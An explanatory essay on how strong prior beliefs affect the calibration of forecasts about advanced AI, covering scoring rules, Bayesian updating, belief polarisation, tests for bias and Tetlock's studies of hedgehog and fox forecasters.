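# How strong prior beliefs about advanced AI affect the calibration of forecasts

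## Calibration, priors and the people who forecast AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who models the economics of automation, follow the same AI news but disagree about where it leads. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. An intelligence explosion here means a runaway burst of progress that yields AI more competent than any human expert.

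Many people who forecast advanced AI hold very firm views about it, from near-certainty that it is close to near-certainty that it is distant or harmless. It is hard to establish whether such views make a forecaster less well calibrated, because that requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none on the largest AI questions. Much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from weather forecasting, where outcomes are known daily.

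### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, describe the usual check, "binning and counting". An analyst sorts past forecasts into bins by stated probability, then compares the share of events that happened in each bin with the probabilities stated. Here are the results for three invented forecasters who answered the same 100 questions, 30 of which came out "yes".

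| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Careful | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Careful | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Bold | 1% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Bold | 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The base-rate forecaster, who gives every question the overall frequency as its probability, is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The careful forecaster has both calibration and discrimination. The bold forecaster discriminates exactly as well as the careful one but gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1, which this literature calls overconfidence.

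Improving calibration can make forecasts worse. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reexamined a method for correcting the probabilities that image-recognition programs attach to their answers. On a set of pictures in 100 categories, the correction removed more than nine tenths of the measured miscalibration, averaged over seven programs. It also cut the share of correct answers from 77.5% to 48.3%. A human forecaster can likewise become better calibrated but less informative by giving the base rate on every question, so a claim that some group is "well calibrated" means little without knowing how well the group distinguishes events that happen from events that don't.

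Calibration tables are also unstable when there are few forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues took three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and drew a calibration diagram with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three versions differed drastically. Someone with forty resolved questions about AI has even less data.

### Two scores that reward honest reporting

Calibration is only part of accuracy, so researchers usually grade forecasts with a score that measures accuracy as a whole. Here p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

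- Brier score: (p − y)². It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.
- Log score: ln p if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Some authors flip the sign.

Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they believe. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits an early definition to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. The algebra for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. The score to expect is then

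p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (q − p)² depends on the report, and it is zero only when q equals p. The expected log score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also highest when q equals p. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 60% would do best by reporting 100%, and everyone's forecasts would move toward the extremes whatever they believed.

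The average Brier score also splits into parts. In the version that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, it equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the questions were to begin with. For the three invented forecasters the figures are these:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | −0.611 |
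| Careful | 0.150 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.210 | −0.464 |
| Bold | 0.191 | 0.041 | 0.060 | 0.210 | −0.675 |

The bold forecaster loses about two thirds of the benefit of good discrimination. This still leaves a small lead over the base-rate forecaster on the Brier score, but the bold forecaster comes last on the log score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of exactly 0% would receive an infinite log penalty. When forecasters give probabilities near 0 or 1 on AI questions, the choice of score can determine who appears to have done better.

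### Priors, bias and noise

A prior is the probability a forecaster gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Bayes' rule determines how much the evidence should change that probability. A prior is strong if it is so close to 0 or 1, or so firmly held, that ordinary evidence changes it little.

A forecaster can hold a strong prior without being biased. Someone who gives a lottery ticket one chance in ten million has a very strong prior, won't change it because a friend feels lucky, and is very well calibrated. Systematic bias is error in the same direction across many questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports such a bias over an 18-month period, when superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred. Noise is random error that makes some forecasts too high and others too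 low. Averaging many people's forecasts removes much of the noise but not a bias they share. A forecaster can also be biased without a strong prior, for example by having no firm opinions but adding ten percentage points to every forecast about AI.

Firm views alone don't show whether forecasters are well calibrated, so we have to look at their errors. This is hard when the views concern rare events. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world where the chance of a pandemic or other large catastrophe is 2%. Suppose that is the chance per year. In every year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who says 0% scores slightly better than one who correctly says 2%, and the chance of ten such years in a row is about 82%. In most decades, the forecaster who is wrong will therefore have the better track record. The prior that "nothing much will change"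 has the same advantage, because it scores slightly better in most periods even if it understates the chance of a rare, large change.

Outcomes of questions about AI also tend to be correlated. If progress speeds up, forecasts about thirty benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) may all miss in the same direction, so they amount to far fewer than thirty independent tests of the forecaster. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their error bands assume independent, or at least interchangeable, cases. A year of misses in one direction might reflect a bias, or a single surprise that affected all thirty forecasts.

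Sempere also suspects that forecasters' priors about AI often leave out the true hypothesis. Updating on evidence works only if that hypothesis had some weight at the start. Sempere's example is the rise of large language models, which observers generally failed to predict. These observers included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on AI risk for years.

### Why nobody can score AGI forecasts yet

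Most forecasts about advanced AI concern transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to Holden Karnofsky in 2016. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI or a similar milestone arrives.

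Beyond that rough agreement, the definitions differ. Sarma and colleagues list some based on economic value, some on autonomy and some on the ability to do AI research. They also note how much wording affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. One of the most exact definitions is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the institute's panellists agree that such a system exists. But a footnote describes the target as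 beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar.

Differing definitions explain some of the disagreement between forecasters, but probably not all of it. On the institute's survey question, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a median year of 2050. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The system he described need not be on sale or cheap, and he spoke about six months after the survey. Still, it is hard to picture an AI that could overthrow a government but was nowhere near able to do most office work.

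Even a perfect definition would not make the forecasts scorable, because calibration is a property of many forecasts and AGI arrives at most once. Suppose the intelligence explosion does happen before 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast was 50% and Erdil's was 20%, so the outcome was two and a half times as probable on Kokotajlo's forecast. That is only some evidence for his view, and Erdil could fairly reply that things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. If the explosion doesn't happen by then, the evidence for Erdil's view is weaker still, because that outcome was only 1.6 times as probable on his forecast as on Kokotajlo's.

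The horizon is also long, so someone forecasting 2050 may never be corrected, whereas an election forecaster is corrected every year. Some outcomes would leave nobody to score the forecasts. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Sempere points out that very good outcomes undermine the incentives too, because a prize for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth is worth little to people who have it.

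Forecasters therefore turn to proxies that will be measured soon and seem to bear on the large question. One is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a whole survey of such forecasts with the results.

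Proxies also have problems. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts, after which the test could barely separate the leading models. The wording of a question still matters too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the question is whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI operating independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the same proof could settle the institute's question long before Metaculus' question.

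The hardest problem is linking the proxy to the target. Two people can forecast time horizons equally well and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much evidence time horizons provide about it. Sempere complains that some positions on AI risk yield no short-term predictions firm enough to bet on, so nothing short of the catastrophe itself would refute them.

### Four ways of collecting forecasts

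In a tournament, organisers give a fixed group of people a list of questions, collect their probabilities over weeks or months, and reward accuracy. The best-known example for AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that participants deliberated in four stages over four months and were rewarded for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Of the 169 participants, 89 were domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject regardless of their forecasting record. The other 80 were superforecasters, chosen for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the company Good Judgment also adds top performers from its open online tournament to the pool of superforecasters.

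An expert survey asks many specialists the same questions and reports the spread of their answers, usually without rewarding accuracy. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute's current project, surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Other surveys require much less effort, and the answer format can limit what respondents can express. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom had respondents pick some of their probabilities from a menu in steps of 1%, starting at 0%. A respondent who thought an event had a one-in-a-thousand chance had to answer either 0% or at least 1%, which is ten times their actual estimate.

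A forecasting platform is a website where anyone can enter a probability, or a distribution over dates, and revise it as news comes in. The site combines the entries into a community forecast and scores each user once a question resolves. Metaculus is the main one for AI. Its forecasters are mostly unpaid hobbyists, Sempere notes, and its scoring has encouraged them to cover many questions rather than study a few in depth. A given question can have few forecasters. In June 2026, the community's median date for the Millennium question was December 2035, based on forecasts from 17 people.

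A prediction market uses a price instead of a score. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of roughly 20%, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Traders decide for themselves whether to take part, and those with more money have more influence on the price. Sarma and colleagues observe that a bet on a distant event ties up the bettor's capital until the question resolves, so questions about AGI attract few traders. They add that people with stakes in AI companies may have reasons to manipulate the price.

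## What probability theory says about strong priors

Two forecasters can both interpret the same evidence correctly and still end up further apart than they began. This follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

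The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance that transformative AI is near, and a worried forecaster gives it 50%. Both then see a result that is four times as likely if transformative AI is near as if it is not. The sceptic's odds go from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 3.9%. The worried forecaster's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. Both updated correctly, yet the gap between them grew from 49 percentage points to 76.

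On the log-odds scale, where multiplication becomes addition, both moved by the same amount, ln 4 (about 1.39). Here is what happens if more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength arrive.

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Worried forecaster | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 49 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 80% | 76 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 94.1% | 80 | 4.6 |
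| 3 | 39.3% | 98.5% | 59 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 72.1% | 99.6% | 27 | 4.6 |

The sceptic needs four such pieces of evidence to pass 50%. Someone who started at one in a million would need ten.

If the first result had been equally strong but pointed the other way, the worried forecaster would have dropped to 20% and the sceptic to 0.25%, narrowing the gap to about 20 points. So we can't conclude that forecasters are open-minded just because the gap between them narrows, or that either side is biased just because they fail to converge, as happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

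### When shared evidence brings opinions together

With enough shared evidence, most starting disagreements should fade. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to this effect in 1962. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarizes it as saying that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree given enough common data.

"Too opinionated" has an exact meaning here. Under the condition in Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the first person must give probability zero to everything the second does. If the two then share a growing stream of evidence that eventually settles every question, the first person is certain that their opinions will merge. The size of their initial disagreement doesn't matter, so they can satisfy the condition even if one gives an event 99% and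 the other 1%. But if one gives it 0% and the other one in a million, the theorem no longer guarantees that the person who gave one in a million will expect agreement, because no likelihood ratio can raise a probability of zero. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, an answer of 0% could have meant "impossible" or "below half a percent", and evidence could raise only the second.

The theorem also assumes an infinite stream of evidence, and merging can be slow. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%, but neither rules anything out. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but they still differ by 23 points on some claim about the coin's long-run behaviour. In 80 further simulations, with coins drawn from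 the first person's prior, the largest such difference averaged 49 points after 500 tosses and 30 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, which the second person had thought extremely unlikely. In another QuantEcon example, one person is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain that it's 75%, so the data never change either view.

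AI forecasters have far fewer outcomes to learn from than 600 coin tosses, and those outcomes concern very different kinds of events. They might come to agree about next year's benchmarks long before they agree about AGI.

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 is easy to misapply here. As *Change My View?* (2026) explains, it covers people who start with the same prior. If their current probabilities for an event then become common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be identical. A forecasting platform that publishes everyone's probabilities partly meets the common-knowledge condition, but the theorem doesn't apply to people whose priors differ.

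*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) finds that a test against data can reject any honestly reported opinion, even if it would never merge with others.

### When shared evidence pushes opinions apart

In the example above, both forecasters became more worried, but people who see the same evidence sometimes move in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can be rational, though many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so Alice becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player and Bob becomes less confident.

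The same board has a likelihood ratio above 1 for Alice and below 1 for Bob. This can happen only if something besides the hypothesis affects the evidence, in this case who has which colour. If Alice and Bob agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must update their beliefs in the same direction.

Jern and colleagues use this idea to model people who read two conflicting studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. In the model, Alice gives an 80% chance that it does, but only a 20% chance that the expert consensus agrees. Bob holds the opposite views. Studies usually find the truth if the consensus is right, but are equally likely to come out either way if it is wrong. A split result is therefore evidence that the consensus is wrong, and because Alice and Bob each think the consensus probably opposes their view, both become more confident. With the paper's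 numbers, Alice's estimate rises from 80% to about 88% and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%. Jern and colleagues say the results of the original experiment can't rule out that people reasoned this way, but don't claim that they did.

They give a similar explanation for an experiment in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a breakdown that caused no disaster, and both became surer of their views. A supporter may expect breakdowns even in a safe plant and be reassured that the safeguards worked, while an opponent may think a safe plant wouldn't break down at all. People can disagree in the same way when a developer catches an AI model misbehaving in a safety test.

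Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, finds that people can move apart even if they agree completely on how the evidence arose. Danenberg's example concerns economic and immigration policy, but the numbers work equally well for two claims about AGI, that it is close and that it is dangerous:

| | Both true | Only "close" | Only "dangerous" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
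| Sceptic | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The worried forecaster gives each claim 62.5%, and the sceptic gives each 37.5%. They then learn that the claims are either both true or both false. This rules out the two middle columns without favouring either of the other two. The worried forecaster rises to 75% on both claims, and the sceptic falls to 25%. So an argument that links two questions without answering either can push two people further apart, even if both understand it.

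More evidence won't necessarily bring forecasters into agreement. Danenberg cites work by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz in which people who are unsure how to interpret a signal can still disagree after seeing it infinitely many times. Most evidence about AGI is similarly hard to interpret, since forecasters disagree about what a benchmark score means for the wider economy.

### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

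Confident forecasters tend to believe that they are well calibrated. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster must believe this about themselves. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

In Dawid's setting, a forecaster gives a probability each day for an event the next day, knowing how all earlier events turned out. Someone picks a test set of days, using any rule as long as they decide whether to include each day before its outcome is known. The forecaster must be certain that, as the test set grows without limit, the share of events that happen will match the average probability they gave for those days.

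The proof uses the forecast errors Y − p, where Y is the outcome (1 or 0) and p is the forecast. In the forecaster's own view, each error has an expected value of zero whatever happened earlier. Dawid adds up the errors in the test set, dividing the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the variance of the sum is at most π²/24. A sum like this converges to a finite value with probability 1, which implies that the average error shrinks to zero.

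But "with probability 1" here means according to the forecaster's own beliefs. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person's beliefs are coherent, but they will turn out to be wrong within days.

Dawid thought his theorem exposed a flaw in the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's temperature, and 80 of the first 100 temperatures are above it. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of at least 80 was about one in two billion. Yet a coherent forecaster can't conclude that their medians are too low, because their probabilities already give each new temperature a 50% chance of being above its median, whatever the record so far. Dawid wondered whether any prior would let a forecaster take their track record into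 account and stay coherent, but Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

Dawid advises treating your own probabilities like the output of a statistical program and revising or replacing them if they fail a test chosen in advance, even though doing so is incoherent. Kadane objected that no finite run of failures contradicts a claim about the infinite long run, so it is unclear when to give up on your probabilities. Dawid conceded that no clear logical principle settles this. In practice, though, a failure that had one chance in two billion under your own probabilities seems like enough reason to revise them.

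Coherence leads to real calibration when the forecaster's prior covers a family of models that includes the true one. Under fairly weak conditions, the evidence will then eventually lead the forecaster to the true model. Sempere suspects that priors about AI often leave out the true hypothesis, in which case this guarantee would not apply.

### How to tell a bias from a strong prior

Disagreement and confidence don't prove bias, so a test for bias has to look at how forecasters chose their priors or how they updated them. Forecasters would be biased if they updated too little, double-counted evidence that supports their view, or chose a reference class to fit their conclusion.

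A sceptic who starts at 1% and gives evidence half its proper weight in log-odds would be at about 14% after the four pieces of evidence in the first table, when they should be at 72%. This underreaction is easy to detect if many of their questions resolve, because events whose probability they raised happen more often than the new figure implies, and events whose probability they lowered happen less often.

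Even without outcomes, one can check whether forecasters' revisions were predictable. Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that a Bayesian's present belief must match their best estimate of their later belief. If you expect next year's news to make you more worried on average, you should be more worried now. Standard Bayesian theory therefore allows polarisation but rules out predictable polarisation, as Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees a similar pattern of predictable revision in AI. When a new model such as GPT-4 comes out, many people who weren't worried about AI risk become much more worried. That makes sense if the progress surprised them, but not if they already expected it.

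Forecasts can drift steadily in one direction without being biased. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that such drift is normal for questions about whether something will happen by a deadline. For example, a forecast might be 10% today and fall to 9% tomorrow if the event doesn't happen. The 10% forecast is rational if the event has a 1.1% chance of happening tomorrow, which would raise the forecast to 100%. The forecast has about a 99% chance of falling slightly, but its expected value tomorrow is still 10%.

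Large rises from a low starting probability are harder to justify. Someone who gives an event a 1% probability can't coherently give more than a 2% chance of ever raising that probability to 50%, because their average future probability would then be above 1%. If far more than one in fifty of a sceptic's 1% forecasts on unrelated questions later rise above 50%, the initial forecasts were too low.

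Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the same principle into a general test. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, someone about to watch two coin tosses gives a 25% chance of two heads, so their uncertainty is 3/16, and it will fall to zero once they have seen both tosses. Their movement will be 1/16 if the first toss is tails and 5/16 if it is heads, which averages 3/16. The test can be applied without judging how much each piece of news should have changed the forecast.

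Different errors leave different traces. This is how each one compares with a Bayesian who saw the same evidence, in the simple settings that Augenblick and Rabin analyse:

| Error | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Giving new evidence too little weight | Too small | Too small |
| Giving new evidence too much weight | Too large | Too large |
| Giving the prior too little weight | Too large | Too small |
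| Giving the prior too much weight (if the error is strong) | Too small | Too large |

On this test, more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events showed about 20% more movement than the fall in their uncertainty justified. So the typical forecaster in that group changed their mind too much. A minority may still have been stubborn, especially since people who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. But the test can't identify a stubborn person from one question, because a single series of very small changes is always consistent with Bayesian updating. Someone whose AGI forecast has barely changed in ten years might have seen nothing they consider strong evidence.

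The same person can also update too much in some cases and too little in others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) find that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), participants underreacted to signals when inferring an underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when forecasting future outcomes. If this carries over to AI, people might overreact to a new model when forecasting benchmark scores and underreact to it when judging whether AGI is near.

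Double-counting tends to produce overconfidence. Suppose the worried forecaster reads about one result in three places and treats the reports as independent evidence. They go from 50% to 98.5%, when they should stop at 80%. If they do this only with news that supports their view, their probabilities will be too extreme on that side, and good and bad news of equal strength will move their log-odds by different amounts. Unequal movement could also be rational, as in the model of the death penalty studies. To tell whether it is rational or due to double-counting, forecasters can write down in advance how probable each possible result is if AGI is near and if it isn't. This also helps them catch inconsistent updates. If a strong benchmark result would take someone from 50% to 80%, and they think a strong result is as likely as a weak one, then a weak result must take them down to 20%, so becoming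 more worried after either result is an error.

Reference classes, the sets of past cases from which forecasters take base rates, give even more freedom. Dawid mentions a standard formula for estimating the chance of success on the next trial after r successes in n trials, (r + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to the fact that no year so far has brought AGI, it gives these chances for next year, as of the end of 2026:

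| Start of the count | Years without AGI | Chance next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that founded the field | 70 | 1.4% |
| 2012, the breakthrough of deep learning | 14 | 6.3% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 16.7% |

All three starting points are defensible, but the highest answer is twelve times the lowest. One sign of bias in the data would be a forecaster who changes the type of reference class from question to question but always reaches conclusions in the same direction. A stronger check is to have someone else choose the class before anyone works out the base rate, and see whether the forecasts shift. Dawid's theorem similarly requires the test days to be chosen without knowing that day's weather, because someone who chose them afterwards could make any forecaster look bad.

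### Correlated questions

All of these checks need many questions, and the correlation between AI questions reduces how many a forecaster effectively has. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, then n questions contain about as much information about a forecaster's average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 20 questions the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of questions |
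|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

When the correlation between questions is ρ, adding more questions hardly helps, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand benchmarks provide less information than two independent questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each of twenty benchmark scores, and all twenty results come out higher. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have about a one-in-a-million chance of this. Now suppose the year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each score independently has a 90% chance of beating its median in a fast year and a 10% chance in a slow one. Each score still has a 50% chance overall of beating its median, so the medians are correct. But the chance that all twenty beat their medians is now about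 6%, because they all depend on whether the year is fast, so the twenty misses are much weaker evidence of poor calibration than twenty independent misses would be.

Errors can also be correlated because the same person made the forecasts. Harrison's *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration should never regard two events as independent. For example, someone whose estimates run low may underestimate both the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, though the two are unrelated. This second kind of correlation is the bias researchers want to find.

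Feedback helps separate this bias from a shared surprise. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that coherent forecasters who learn all earlier outcomes before each forecast always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they expect it on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. A forecaster who sets twenty medians in January gets no feedback between them. By the following January, they have seen how fast the first year was, so results should be as likely to fall below their new medians as above them. A well-calibrated forecaster would have only about a 3% chance of seeing most results beat the medians five years in a row. By this standard, the 18 months of underestimates that Todd reported amount to one or two yearly tests, however many benchmarks they covered.

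## Studies of committed forecasters in politics and psychology

AI forecasters have too short a record to distinguish a bias from a surprise that all forecasters shared, but political forecasters have a much longer one. It dates back to a 1984 committee meeting on American-Soviet relations. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed there that renowned experts made confident predictions that contradicted one another, and that counterarguments didn't change their minds. Tetlock then collected experts' forecasts for about 20 years and checked them against events. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2017), first published in 2005.

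### Hedgehogs and foxes

The 284 experts had more than 12 years' experience on average, and included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins's chapter *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives the total as more than 82,000 predictions, while Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner count 28,000 in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The larger figure probably counts the three outcomes separately.

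Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were the most accurate. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that specialists did about as well as professionals forecasting outside their specialty, though both did better than undergraduates.

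Some experts consistently forecast better than others. Their style of thinking explained the difference, while their politics, qualifications and access to classified information did not. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs applied a single theory to many subjects and were far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes drew on several approaches and often qualified their own arguments. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better and sometimes also beat the "more of the same" rule.

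Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. Hedgehogs therefore did worse than the hypothetical bold forecaster described earlier, who could tell likely events from unlikely ones but gave probabilities that were too extreme. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs were wrong more often than right when they were boldest. They also overpredicted change more than foxes did. Extreme optimists overestimated the chance of improvement, and extreme pessimists overestimated the chance of decline.

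The hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own specialties were especially weak. LeCompte suggests this may be because their accuracy falls the further ahead they project a rigid theory, and because greater knowledge may make their thinking less flexible. The first effect can be large. If a theory has a 90% chance of holding for each successive year but the forecaster treats it as certain, a one-year forecast is overconfident by 10 percentage points and a five-year forecast by about 41, because 0.9⁵ is about 59%.

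According to LeCompte, holding an extreme view was a significant handicap for hedgehogs but slightly helped foxes. This suggests the harm came more from how the experts used their views than from the views themselves. However, Tetlock couldn't randomly assign people to be hedgehogs, so some other trait might explain both their thinking style and their errors.

Tetlock also tested several defences of the hedgehogs. Giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true didn't close the gap under any reasonable scheme, and neither did adjusting for question difficulty. In a 2011 Cato Unbound debate, John Cochrane and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita objected that hedgehogs may do better at conditional forecasts, which concern what would follow if something else happened. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* that the data left room for such claims, but that neither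 critic had shown interest in helping to design a better study.

The public probably hears more from hedgehogs than from foxes, because Tetlock found that overconfident experts tended to be more prominent in the media.

### How experts explained their misses

A wrong forecast should make an expert less confident in the theory behind it. Before the outcome was known, Tetlock asked experts how confident they were in their view of a situation, how likely an event was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate from their answers how much their confidence should change after the outcome.

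LeCompte reports that after a miss, hedgehogs moved 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required and foxes moved 59%. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required amount and foxes 60%. To see what this does, take an expert who is 80% confident in a theory. The expert gives an event a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if the rival theory is right. With Tetlock's averages, the expert's later confidence would be:

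| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average expected in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 57% | 89% | 80% |
| Fox | 67% | 85% | 80% |
| Hedgehog | 76% | 87% | 84% |

The fox reacts too little to both good and bad news, so on average the fox's confidence stays the same. But before seeing the news, the hedgehog can expect it to raise their confidence by about four points. A strong prior can't explain this, because a Bayesian's present belief must match their best estimate of their later belief. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

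LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used after a miss:

- The test of the forecast was logically flawed.
- An unlikely outside shock intervened.
- It almost happened.
- The forecast was right but just off on timing.
- Nobody can predict such things.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was bad luck.

Any of these defences can be true. If a coup fails by a narrow margin, someone who gave it a 60% chance may have understood the country well. But a forecaster who asks for credit for near misses should also lose some for narrow successes, and should accept the same defence from rivals. Hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did and tended not to allow rivals the near-miss defence. Partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs, who had more of them, but only implausibly large amounts of credit eliminated the foxes' lead.

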